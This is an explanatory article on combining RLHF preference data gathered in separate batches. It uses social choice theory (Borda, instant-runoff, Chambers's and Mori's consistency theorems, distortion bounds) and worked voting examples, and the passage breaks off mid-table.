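# Combining human preference data collected in separate batches: which voting rules and reward models can be merged

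## What is being combined: annotations, votes and reward models

Preference data records people's judgments about which of several AI outputs is best. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to adjust a model that has already learned to predict text. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

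The judgments usually arrive in batches. A batch is a set of judgments that someone collects and processes together, such as one week's annotations or the work of one organisation's annotators. Someone eventually has to combine the batches into one ranking or one reward model. The pooled result is what a rule returns when it runs once on the judgments from all batches. Whether merging separately processed batches reproduces the pooled result depends on the rule and on what information is kept from each batch. Election officials who count by district have the same problem, so much of the vocabulary comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules.

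### From a comparison to a reward model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides the process into four steps. Annotators rank several outputs. If more than one annotator ranked the same output, someone aggregates their annotations. The rankings, aggregated or not, train a reward model, and the reward model steers the fine-tuning of the language model. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons directly. They still need the first two steps.)

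Annotators can express preferences in several forms. Choosing between two responses gives one comparison. Choosing one response out of four gives three comparisons, since the chosen response beats each of the others, but the order of the others remains unknown. Ranking all four responses gives all six pairwise comparisons. These preferences are not ground truth in the way that the answer to a sum is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

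A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. Developers usually connect rewards to comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response *a* beats response *b* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A reward gap of 0.62 means that *a* wins about 65% of the time. A gap of zero means 50%, and doubling the gap to 1.24 gives about 78%. The formula also gives the gap from the win rate. If *a* wins 65 of 100 comparisons with *b*, the best-fitting gap is ln(65/35), or about 0.62. Training does this for all the comparisons at once, searching for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, so two reward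 models can make the same predictions even if all their scores differ.

Two different groups of annotators could produce that 65%. Each annotator might waver and pick *a* about 65% of the time, or 65 annotators might firmly prefer *a* while 35 firmly prefer *b*. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume something like the first case, a single true reward function that people report with some noise. In the second case, fitting the model amounts to holding a vote under a rule that nobody explicitly chose.

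### Why the data comes in batches

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that collects preference data in batches by design. Meta used it to develop its social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which went through 15 versions from January 2024 on. After each release, the team selects conversations from internal and public use, and annotators compare alternative responses by how engaging they are. The team trains Bradley–Terry reward models on those comparisons, trains the next chat model against the reward models, and compares the new version with the old one on live users before repeating the cycle.

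Four of the preference batches carry dates between 23 September and 29 December 2024, and each reward model trains on all the batches collected by then. In ready-made conversations, the September model agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch, but only 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three, where chance is 50%. For comparisons made during live chats, its agreement on the later batches fell to between 50% and 51.3%. The December model, trained on all four batches, scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on each of them in the ready-made conversations. So the batches were far from interchangeable, but one model could fit them all. Nie and colleagues credit the nearly constant annotation guidelines for this fit, which is plausible but untested.

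Meta had worked this way earlier for *Llama 2* (2023), collecting annotations weekly. These came to over a million comparisons, each between responses from two variants of the model. Meta kept collecting them because a better chat model writes different responses, and a reward model that has not been trained on such responses quickly loses accuracy. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the general loop: fit a reward model, update the language model against it, sample new pairs of responses from the updated model, send them to annotators, and repeat.

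Even a single round of annotation may involve several vendors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset with more than 40,000 samples and over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI managed the annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and Translated managed those for prompts in languages other than English. Annotators graded each pair from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better), with no zero. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, near −2 or 2, while Translated's gave more hedged grades, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may train people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Because the vendor and the prompts changed together, the grades alone can't separate these two explanations.

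Country is another natural way to divide preference data into batches. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) gathered 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who each picked one response out of four. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which is unusual and lets researchers see disagreement about the same responses.

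Some batches can't be pooled, for legal or practical reasons. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) argues that most users are unwilling to share their data and that collecting it centrally may breach European and Californian privacy law. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) cites restrictions on moving data between jurisdictions. Both use federated learning, in which the data stays where it is and only model updates are sent to a central server.

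### Five ways to count five ballots

Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that an election has a fixed list of candidates, and that theorists often assume every voter ranks all of them. An annotator sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses, and the goal is a function that can score responses nobody has seen yet. The election setting is still the place to begin because it is simpler, and a merging method that fails there is unlikely to work in harder settings.

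Suppose five annotators each rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

- two rank them A, B, C
- two rank them C, B, A
- one ranks them B, A, C

| Rule or concept | How it works | On these ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each ballot counts for its top option, and the most votes win | A and C tie with 2 votes; B has 1 |
| Borda | With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1, a last place 0 | B wins with 6; A has 5, C has 4 |
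| Instant-runoff | Drop the option with the fewest top places, pass its ballots to their next choice, and repeat until one option has a majority | B drops out, its ballot goes to A, and A beats C 3–2 |
| Condorcet winner | The option that a majority prefers to each other option, head to head | B, which beats A 3–2 and C 3–2 |
| Kemeny | The ranking that agrees with the most pairwise judgments on the ballots | B, A, C, which agrees with 9 of 15 |

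B has the fewest first places but is everyone's first or second choice, so it can win or lose depending on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 ballots in which Borda, instant-runoff and a third rule produce three different rankings of the same three options.

Plurality and Borda are scoring rules, which give each option points for its position on each ballot and elect the option with the most points. Being the Condorcet winner is a property of an option rather than a complete voting rule, since sometimes no option has it. For example, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Kemeny still returns a ranking in that case, or several tied ones.

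Pairwise wins connect Borda scores to reward models. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, shows that an option's Borda score is its number of pairwise wins across all ballots. Here B beats A three times and C three times, so its score is 6. A Bradley–Terry model can be fitted to the same comparisons, with one reward per option. At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually had. If every pair comes up equally often, a higher reward always means more predicted wins, so ranking the options by reward gives the Borda order.

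*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the general result that standard RLHF implements Borda, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise calls the aggregation "Borda-like". The Stanford chapter notes that the match is not exact in practice, because annotation projects oversample some kinds of response and different groups of annotators judge different pairs.

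### Where batches can be merged

Batches can be combined at roughly four points. A single annotator's data is the smallest possible batch, so the same four points exist within an ordinary dataset.

The earliest point at which batches can be combined is the raw judgments, by putting all the comparisons in one file and fitting once, as Nie and colleagues do with each new batch. This gives the pooled result by definition, but not necessarily the most accurate reward model. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on all their subsets together, it scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, a test of reward-model accuracy, compared with 79.9% when trained on the three English subsets and 82.4% when trained on the multilingual subset alone.

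A batch's judgments can also be replaced by a summary, such as its vote counts, Borda totals or a table of pairwise wins. Summaries from different batches are usually merged by adding them.

Third, one can fit a separate reward model to each batch, then combine either the models or their rewards. In *Towards Federated RLHF*, a server combines the models into a global one. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), each group computes rewards locally and the server combines them, giving more weight to groups that the system has served badly so far.

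The last point is the final verdict, which can be a winner, a ranking, or one label per comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) evaluates its reward models on labels that each combine four annotations by majority vote. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three grades that agree most, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the three grades are −1, 1 and 1, two of the three annotators slightly prefer the second response, but the average of one third rounds to 0, and the sample is dropped from reward-model training as a tie.

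Three procedures that can all be described as "combining everyone's preferences" merge at different points, which can change the winner. In an example from *Jackpot!*, five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

In everyone's pooled comparisons, red has 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives red a reward about 0.31 higher than blue's. The model therefore predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, even though three of the five people chose blue over red.

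If we fit a separate model for each person and count each model's highest-scoring colour as one vote, blue wins 3–2. This method combines only the votes, which don't record second places.

Average the fitted models, and the answer depends on something that the rankings don't contain. Say each person's model gives 1 to the top colour, 0 to the middle one and −1 to the last. Red then averages 0.4 and blue 0.2, so red wins. If the three blue-first models happen to come out with gaps twice as wide (2, 0 and −2), blue averages 0.8 and red stays at 0.4. Nobody changed their mind. When a person's choices are perfectly consistent, wider gaps always fit them better, so the width comes from technical settings such as a penalty on large rewards. (Averaging scores is only one way to average models, but the scale problem is a good reason to be wary of it.)

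### Three tests for a merging method

A rule is composable from results if its pooled result can be computed from only the batches' final results and sizes. A rule fails this test if two sets of batches can have the same results and sizes but different pooled results. Borda fails, as we can see by splitting the five ballots on A, B and C into a batch of three (the two A, B, C ballots and the single B, A, C ballot) and a batch of two (both C, B, A). The first batch has Borda totals of 5, 4 and 0 for A, B and C, and the second has 0, 2 and 4. The batch rankings are therefore A, B, C and C, B, A, and B wins the pooled vote with 6 points. If the single B, A, C ballot is changed to A, B, C, the first batch's totals become 6, 3 and 0. Both batches keep the same rankings and sizes, but the pooled totals are now 6, 5 and 4, so A wins.

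Reinforcement asks for less. It requires that options winning in each of two separate groups are exactly the winners when the groups are joined. Write W(X) for the set of winners in group X, a set because ties happen. The condition is that whenever W(X) and W(Y) have an option in common,

$$W(X + Y) = W(X) \cap W(Y)$$

Reinforcement applies only when the two groups share a winner. Many authors, including Dai and Fleisig, call the property consistency. Dai and Fleisig state it for rules that pick a single winner. Borda satisfies reinforcement because an option with the top total in both groups also has the top total in the sum, and any option that scores below it in either group scores below it in the sum.

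Neither test implies the other. Borda passes reinforcement but isn't composable from results. An artificial rule that returns A when the number of ballots is even and B when it is odd does the opposite. It is composable from results, because we can tell from each batch's result whether its size is odd or even, and that is enough to work out the pooled result. But it fails reinforcement, because two odd batches both return B and their pool returns A.

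The third test is whether a rule is composable from summaries, meaning that its pooled result can be computed by merging a stated summary of each batch. For Borda, the three point totals are enough. The summary has to be stated because nearly every rule passes if any summary is allowed. Any rule that ignores voters' names is composable from a full tally of how many people submitted each possible ranking, since the tallies can be added and the rule applied to the sum. This tally has only six lines with three options, but it has 3,628,800 with ten, and a batch that reports it at that size has more or less handed over its raw data. So for most rules the practical question is how much each batch must keep.

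## Combining only the winners of each batch

Organisations can combine batches with the least data by sharing only the winner of each. With four responses to choose from, this takes two bits per batch, and no individual judgment has to leave the organisation that collected it. But the winners alone rarely determine the pooled result.

Suppose two batches of nine annotators vote for their favourite response, and plurality decides.

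| | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Batch 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | C |
| Pooled | 5 | 8 | 5 | B |

B wins the pooled vote without winning either batch, so choosing between the batch winners will miss it. A merging function that returns B whenever two equal batches have winners A and C would get this case right but fail in others. Suppose all nine annotators in batch 1 choose A, while batch 2 splits 5 for C and 4 for A. The winners are still A and C, with nine annotators in each batch, but A now wins the pooled vote 13–5. The merging function gets the same input in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

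Even with only two options, the winners of each batch don't determine the winner of the pooled votes. If A wins batch 1 by 5–4 and B wins batch 2 by 9–0, B wins the pool 13–5. If A wins batch 1 by 9–0 and B wins batch 2 by 5–4, A wins the pool 13–5. *The distortion of distributed voting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris, 2019) cites the 2016 US presidential election, which Donald Trump won with 46.1% of the popular vote to Hillary Clinton's 48.2%.

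### Voting directly and voting through groups

Chambers (2007), in *Consistent representative democracy*, studied voting rules for which the grouping makes no difference. He called the property representative consistency. Write *f* for the rule and *x* for the full list of votes. Divide the annotators into batches N₁ to N_K, and write x with a batch as its subscript for the votes in that batch. The requirement is that for every list of votes and every division into batches,

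$$f(x) = f\left(f(x_{N_1})^{N_1}, \ldots, f(x_{N_K})^{N_K}\right)$$

The superscripts mean that everyone in a batch is treated as having voted for the batch's winner, so a batch of 900 counts a hundred times as much as a batch of nine. In the table above, this second vote is a 9–9 tie between A and C, and plurality fails.

For a unanimous rule (one that elects an option whenever everybody votes for it), representative consistency is equivalent to being composable from results, even though it requires the same rule to do the merging. Suppose the winners and sizes of the batches determine the pooled result, and replace every vote with the winner of its batch. By unanimity, each batch keeps its winner, and its size doesn't change. The pooled result therefore stays the same, which is all that representative consistency requires. So if a unanimous rule isn't representatively consistent, no other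 function can merge its results using only batch winners and sizes.

### The rules that pass are vetoes

Chambers identified every rule that is unanimous, anonymous (it doesn't matter who cast which vote) and representatively consistent. He calls them partial priority rules. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, restates the theorem, which assumes a finite list of options and a countably infinite supply of potential voters, so there is no upper limit on group size.

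A partial priority rule is based on a diagram that places some options below others. Any two options must have a single highest option at or below both, called their meet. The rule elects the meet of all the options that received at least one vote. If A, B and C form a vertical line with A at the top and C at the bottom, one vote for C elects C, and A wins only if everyone votes for it.

The diagram can also branch, with A and C side by side and B below both, so that B is the meet of A and C. With the counts in the table, each batch contains a vote for B, so each batch returns B and so does the pool. With the changed counts, batch 1 returns A because everyone chose it, and batch 2 returns B because it has votes for both A and C. Merging A and B gives B, as do the pooled votes. The rule therefore passes, but it elects an option with no votes over one with 13 out of 18.

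Chambers describes these rules as letting each voter veto certain options. They work badly for judging quality because one mistaken click can decide the result. If each of 100 annotators independently has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong response, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The rules do work for safety flags. If the policy is to hold back any response that at least one annotator has flagged, each batch can report "flagged" or "not flagged", and the merged answer will always be right.

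Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, proves that the vote counts stop affecting the pooled result, and a small example shows why. There are infinitely many possible vote shares but only finitely many options, so two different shares must produce the same winner. Suppose 6–4 and 7–3 splits between A and B do this. In any larger group with at least six votes for A and four for B, we can put six of A's supporters and four of B's in one batch. If one of B's supporters in that batch switches to A, the split changes from 6–4 to 7–3, but the batch's winner stays the same, and so does the pooled result.

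We can repeat this with another ten voters at a time, taking a group of 1,000 from 6–994 to 997–3 without changing the result. The same holds for even smaller minorities. Copying the whole group doesn't change the result, because each copy can be a batch and every batch reports the same winner. With enough copies, any minority grows past those thresholds. The result is therefore the same at 1% support as at 99%, as long as both options receive at least one vote.

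*Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies* (Bervoets and Merlin, 2010) drops the requirement that both stages use the same rule and the assumption of an unlimited supply of voters, either of which might be blamed for the problem. It fixes the number of voters and allows each batch its own rule, with another rule for the final stage. The final stage uses only the winners, not the batch sizes.

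Suppose two voters choose A and three choose B, and we split them into three batches. If we put both A voters in one batch, one B voter in the next and two in the last, the winners are A, B and B. If we instead give each A voter a separate batch and put the B voters together, the winners are A, A and B. The votes are the same, so the final stage has to return the same result for both lists. Its result can therefore depend on which options appear among the winners, but not on how often they appear.

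Bervoets and Merlin consider any finite number of options and require that a batch elect an option that everyone in it chose, and that the way voters are grouped never change the final winner. They prove that either the final winner is the same whatever the votes, or there is an option for which any one voter can change the result when everyone else votes for it. With two options, the only rules whose winner depends on the votes are those that elect one option if it gets every vote and the other option otherwise.

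A weaker condition requires only that a batch with one annotator elect that annotator's choice. This also allows parity rules, such as one where A wins if it has an odd number of votes and B wins otherwise. The batch winners determine the overall winner, because A's total is odd exactly when A wins an odd number of batches. But if two annotators both vote for A, B wins, and any annotator can flip the result by changing their vote.

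### Votes on a scale

The argument with 6–4 and 7–3 splits needs a finite list of possible results. Chambers also proves that, without this limit, when any two options both receive votes and no others do, a unanimous, anonymous and representatively consistent rule must return either the same result for every split or a different result for every proportion. Majority rule does neither, since it returns the same result at 51% and 90% but a different one at 49%. A rule therefore needs infinitely many possible results to avoid vetoes.

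When annotators score responses on a continuous scale, we can calculate the overall average from the batch averages by weighting each by its batch size. Suppose annotators in one batch score a response 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and annotators in another score it 0.9 and 0.9. The batch averages are 0.5 and 0.9, and their weighted average is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9)/5 = 0.66, which is also the average of all five scores. (Without the weights we would get 0.7.) The same method doesn't work for medians. The batch medians are 0.4 and 0.9, and counting the first three times and the second twice gives a median of 0.4, while the median of the five original scores is 0.9.

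The ordinary average belongs to a larger family, the quasi-arithmetic means. Choose a continuous, strictly increasing function *g*, apply it to every score, take the ordinary average, and convert back:

$$f(x) = g^{-1}\left(\frac{g(x_1) + \cdots + g(x_n)}{n}\right)$$

Chambers draws on a classical theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti. For scores between 0 and 1, the quasi-arithmetic means are the only rules that are unanimous, anonymous, representatively consistent, continuous and strictly monotonic (raising anyone's score always raises the result). Without strict monotonicity, other rules also qualify, including the minimum, which is again a veto. The geometric mean meets all five conditions when scores are positive, but if zeros are allowed, a single zero makes the result zero.

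The batch averages must stay unrounded. Suppose three batches contain the grades (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). Rounded to whole numbers, their averages are 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33 and round to 1. But the nine original grades average 1.56, which rounds to 2. HelpSteer3-Preference rounds its averaged grades to whole numbers, so its final labels could not be merged with another organisation's as if they were averages.

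Chambers also shows that a quasi-arithmetic mean can come as close as we like to majority rule between two options. Votes against count as 0 and votes in favour as 1, and *g* rises steeply near both ends of the scale and is almost flat between them. In one version of his construction, *g* runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.01, 0.49), then to (0.99, 0.5), then to (1, 1). A batch with 60% in favour gives 0.992, and one with 40% in favour gives about 0.008.

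The small differences between these numbers and 0 or 1 encode the vote share, though they look like noise. Applying *g* to 0.992 gives back 0.6. If three equal batches have 60%, 60% and 0% in favour, their reports are 0.992, 0.992 and 0, and the merged result is about 0.008, which correctly indicates that only 40% of everyone was in favour. If the reports are rounded to 1, 1 and 0, the motion passes. So the method works because each batch's report in effect contains its counts. Reporting the counts directly is simpler, and a later section covers that option.

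Chambers interprets a result such as 0.992 as a lottery that picks the first option with that probability. He notes that the trick no longer works with three or more options under a natural form of monotonicity, which requires that an option's share of the result depend only on the support for that option and never fall when that support rises. The ordinary average is then the only rule that also satisfies unanimity and anonymity.

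### Reporting a ranking instead of a winner

A batch could report a whole ranking, which contains more information than a winner. The ranking from a Borda count isn't enough, as the earlier five-ballot example showed. Mori asks whether any reasonable rule would do better. He lets each person rank the options with ties allowed, and considers rules that turn the rankings of any finite group into one ranking, again with ties allowed. He imposes four conditions:

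- Representative consistency: everyone in a batch can be given the batch's ranking without changing the overall ranking.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone in a group strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group's ranking.
- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which people hold which rankings.
- Neutrality: swapping the names of the options swaps them in the result and does nothing else.

His first theorem is that no rule satisfies all four conditions if there are at least four options and the set of potential voters is countably infinite.

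One branch of the proof shows how they conflict. Suppose a ranking and its reverse combine into a four-way tie, as they do under Borda. Chambers's theorem, applied with whole rankings as the options, implies that a rule meeting Mori's conditions must be a partial priority rule. Merging any strict ranking with a four-way tie must then give a four-way tie.

Suppose three voters rank four options as A, B, C, D; C, D, A, B; and B, A, D, C. The last two rankings are reverses of each other. If those two voters form a batch, its result is a four-way tie, so the overall result is also a four-way tie. Now suppose the first two voters form a batch instead. Both prefer A to B and C to D, and swapping A with C and B with D turns one ranking into the other, so the batch's result must have A and C tied at the top and B and D tied below them. Both this result and the third voter's ranking put A above D,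 so weak Pareto requires A to be above D in the overall result, which contradicts the four-way tie. Mori shows that the other possible ways to combine a ranking with its reverse also lead to contradictions.

With three options or fewer, two rules qualify, but neither is much use. One puts every option that anybody ranks first into a top tier, removes those options, and repeats. In the earlier example, each of A, B and C is ranked first on at least one of the five ballots, so all three tie. The other rule works the same way from the bottom up, starting with the options that anybody ranks last.

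Mori's result goes further than Chambers's because it also removes the vetoes. Neutrality is unreasonable to require of an election that must name one winner, because the rule has to favour some option even when each gets one vote. A ranking can declare a tie, so neutrality becomes reasonable, but the impossibility remains. Mori also gives the final stage more information than Bervoets and Merlin do, namely full rankings and batch sizes. He uses the same rule at both stages, but weak Pareto and neutrality together imply unanimity, so the earlier replacement argument shows that no other function of the batch rankings and sizes would work either.

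Mori's second theorem covers preferences that have strengths. Each person has a utility for every option, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so utilities of 0, 1 and 2 mean the same as 10, 30 and 50. With at least three options, the same four conditions are incompatible, even without assuming infinitely many potential voters. A stronger version of weak Pareto, in which one person's strict preference prevails when nobody else objects, conflicts with representative consistency even without anonymity and neutrality.

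Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, shows the difficulty most clearly. Suppose one person gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a second is indifferent, and a third gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The totals are equal. If the first two people form a batch, the batch prefers A to B to C, just as the first person does. Because the batch's result doesn't record that the second person was indifferent, both members are then counted as holding that preference at full strength, and A wins with 2, against 1.5 for B and 1 for C.

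Averaging scores avoids this problem because it treats a 0.9 as meaning the same thing from every annotator. If annotators use the scale differently, the averages will still merge perfectly, but the result may not be meaningful.

### How much is lost

A wrong winner might be nearly as good as the right one or far worse. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call the measure of this difference distortion. Each voter has a total value of 1 to divide among *m* options, and an option's welfare is the sum of the values voters give it. Distortion is the highest welfare of any option divided by the welfare of the elected option, in the worst case over all possible values. A distortion of 1 means the best option always wins.

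To define distributed distortion, they divide the voters into *k* batches, elect the option that wins the most batches, and take the worst case over the divisions as well. Range voting elects the option with the highest welfare in each batch, so it needs every voter's numerical values, while plurality needs only their top choices. The bounds in the table assume batches of equal size and the least favorable tie-breaking.

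| Rule | One batch | k equal batches | Bound for m = 4, k = 10 | Actual worst case for m = 4, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 1 | 1 + mk/2 | 21 | about 7.7 |
| Plurality | 1 + m²/2 | 1 + 3m²k/4 | 121 | 41 |

An example with three batches and four options shows where the range-voting bound comes from. In batch 1, everyone values A slightly above 0.25 and the other options slightly below. In batch 2, everyone gives B the full value of 1. In batch 3, everyone gives C slightly more than 0.5 and B slightly less. A, B and C each win a batch, and the tie goes to A. Counting one voter from each batch, B's total welfare is about 0.25 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.75 and A's is about 0.25. B's welfare is therefore about seven times A's, which matches the formula's 1 + 4 × 3/2 = 7.

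The last two columns differ because this construction needs a different winner in every batch, which is impossible with ten batches and four options. Some option must win at least three of the ten batches. The winner then has three batches' worth of support instead of one, which divides the second term of each formula by three and gives 1 + 20/3 ≈ 7.7 and 1 + 120/3 = 41. The upper limits of 21 and 121 are therefore valid, but no set of votes reaches them.

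Range voting is the best possible rule for the batches in this worst-case sense, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that plurality is the best, up to a constant factor, among deterministic rules that use only rankings. Switching rules therefore won't remove the problem. Giving every batch one vote regardless of size can make the problem much worse. With one annotator in the first batch, 99 in the second, and four options, the bound for range voting is 397, because one nearly indifferent annotator can tie with 99 who have strong preferences.

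Sometimes no equal division into batches elects the option with the highest total welfare. Suppose three of six people value A at 0.62 and B at 0.38, and the other three value C at 0.62 and B at 0.38. B has the highest welfare, 2.28 against 1.86 for each of the others. But in any batch of three, at least two people share a favourite, which gets at least 1.24 against 1.14 for B. B therefore loses both batches however the six people are split in half. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues construct examples like this for every number of batches from two up. With plurality, there is always an equal division that elects the pooled winner, and they give an efficient way to find it. However, their method requires knowing everyone's vote, which is already enough to find the pooled winner by counting.

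The worst cases require an unlikely combination of circumstances, in which the winner's supporters barely prefer it, the best option has intense support elsewhere, people with similar views share a batch, and ties break badly. To test ordinary opinions, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues ran simulations on Jester, a dataset of joke ratings from −10 to 10 by about 70,000 users. They took the eight most-rated jokes, drew 100 users who had rated all of them, and rescaled each user's ratings to be non-negative and sum to 1. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of batches and compared range voting, plurality, Borda and a fourth scoring rule.

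Randomly splitting users into five batches raised the average distortion of plurality by 3.71% compared with a single batch, and splitting them into 25 raised it by 6.44%. The increases for the other rules were similar or slightly smaller. This is expected, since a random batch tends to resemble the full pool of users.

They then tried 100 random divisions for each group of users and kept the worst. Plurality had an average distortion of 1.05 with a single batch. With two batches, this rose to 5.03 when each batch had one vote and 4.77 when the batches were weighted. Range voting's average distortion rose from 1 to 4.82 and 4.46, respectively. These increases are surprisingly large for the worst of only 100 random divisions. Very small batches might explain them, at least when each batch has one vote, but the paper doesn't say how it chose the batch sizes or weights.

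Real annotation batches probably fall between these two experiments, since they are neither chosen to produce the worst result nor sampled at random. When a batch corresponds to a country, a vendor or a particular week's model, it groups people with similar views or instructions. The few per cent lost with random batches is therefore more likely an underestimate than a typical figure for preference data.

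## Ranked ballots: when batches agree and the pool does not

Full rankings don't merge better than the top choices that plurality uses. Under some rules that use full rankings, two batches can elect the same option while the pooled ballots elect a different one, which cannot happen under plurality.

Instant-runoff, which eliminates options one at a time, is one of these rules. Suppose 26 annotators, split into two batches of 13, rank three responses, A, B and C. The ballot ABC ranks A first, B second and C third.

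| | ABC | BAC | CAB | Drops out | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | C | A beats B 7–6 |
| Batch 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | B | A beats C 7–6 |
| Pooled | 8 | 9 | 9 | A | B beats C 17–9 |

In batch 1, C has the fewest first places and drops out. Its three ballots go to A, which beats B 7 to 6. In batch 2, B drops out instead, and its three ballots go to A, which beats C 7 to 6. A has only four first places in each batch, but it stays in because one rival has three. That rival is different in each batch, so in the pool B and C each have nine first places and A has eight. A drops out, its ballots all go to B, and B wins.

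A is nevertheless the Condorcet winner in both batches and in the pool. Head to head, it beats B 7–6 and C 10–3 in batch 1, B 10–3 and C 7–6 in batch 2, and each of them 17–9 in the pool. Ranking the responses by how late they are eliminated gives A > B > C in batch 1, A > C > B in batch 2, and B > C > A in the pool. Someone who saw A win both batches and skipped the pooled count would wrongly name A as the pool's instant-runoff winner, although A is arguably the better response.

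The same ballots show that a batch of just two can change the winner. Suppose two of the nine annotators who rank C, A, B never submit their ballots. C now has seven first places and drops out, its ballots go to A, and A beats B 15–9. If the two do submit their ballots, the winner changes from A, their second choice, to B, their last. This is the no-show paradox, in which people get a better result by not voting. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) traces its history for rules that always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Moulin proved in 1988 that with four or more options, every such rule that names a single winner is subject to the paradox. His proof used 25 voters, and later work reduced this to 12, the minimum. With three options, some of these rules avoid the paradox.

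### Rules for which agreement is enough

A rule that satisfies reinforcement can't behave like instant-runoff in the 26-ballot example. When groups X and Y share a winner, reinforcement combines two conditions:

$$W(X) \cap W(Y) \subseteq W(X+Y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad W(X+Y) \subseteq W(X) \cap W(Y)$$

The left-hand condition means that an option that wins every batch also wins the pool, and the right-hand condition means that no other option does. Instant-runoff breaks both here, because A wins every batch but B wins the pool.

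Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because their points add up across batches. Young proved in 1975 that no other anonymous, neutral and continuous rule does, given, as Brandt and colleagues state the theorem, an unlimited supply of potential voters. Continuity means that if we add enough copies of one group's ballots to another group's, every winner of the combined ballots must be a winner of the copied group. A small group can therefore break a much larger group's tie but can't overturn its decision.

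Continuity excludes rules such as plurality with Borda as a tie-breaker. On the two ballots ABC and BCA, A and B have one first place each, and B wins on Borda points, 3–2. B still wins if we make a million copies of both ballots. One more ABC ballot then makes A win, by 1,000,001 first places to 1,000,000. This rule satisfies reinforcement, but it chains two scoring rules. Young showed that without continuity, such chains also meet the remaining conditions.

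Geometry gives a rough idea of why adding points is the only way. Treat each group of ballots as a point, with one coordinate for the number of ABC ballots, one for ACB, and so on. If a rule satisfies reinforcement, the region where A wins contains the sum of any two of its points, which makes it convex (it has no dents). Convex regions can only meet along flat boundaries. On a flat boundary between A and B, some weighted count of the ballots equals zero, and neutrality makes the weights depend only on the positions of the options, so the rule amounts to comparing two point totals. Under instant-runoff, A's region has a dent, since both batches of 13 lie inside the region but their sum lies outside it.

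Smith published a corresponding theorem for rankings in 1973. It requires that if two groups both rank A above B, their pool must do so too. Scoring rules are again the only rules that satisfy this condition together with symmetry between voters, symmetry between options, and continuity. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018) summarises Smith's theorem before extending this line of work to committee elections. The paper adds that Young's version even allows rules that give more points to lower positions, so a further condition is needed to exclude them.

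Smith's version is useful when batches report Borda rankings. If every batch ranks A above B, the pooled ranking will too, even if the batches disagree about everything else. The project then needs point totals only to settle the pairs on which batches differ. (This guarantee doesn't carry over to Bradley–Terry reward models in general, as a later section shows.)

Plurality satisfies reinforcement because it is a scoring rule, but the previous section showed it failing when batches report only their winners. Reinforcement didn't apply there because the batches elected different options. An option can win nearly every batch and still lose the pool. Suppose ten batches have 11 annotators each, and A beats B 6–5 in nine of them but loses the tenth 11–0. B wins the pool 56–54. Under plurality, the batch winners determine the pooled winner when they are all the same, but otherwise we need the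 vote counts.

### The conflict with majority winners

Many people would rather have a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Such a rule can't satisfy reinforcement once there are three or more options. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved a version of this result, and later authors turned it into an example with 13 voters. Keyvan Kardel found a proof that needs only nine, which Brandt and colleagues present. With the options relabelled, it uses these ballots:

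| | Ballots | A against B | A against C | B against C |
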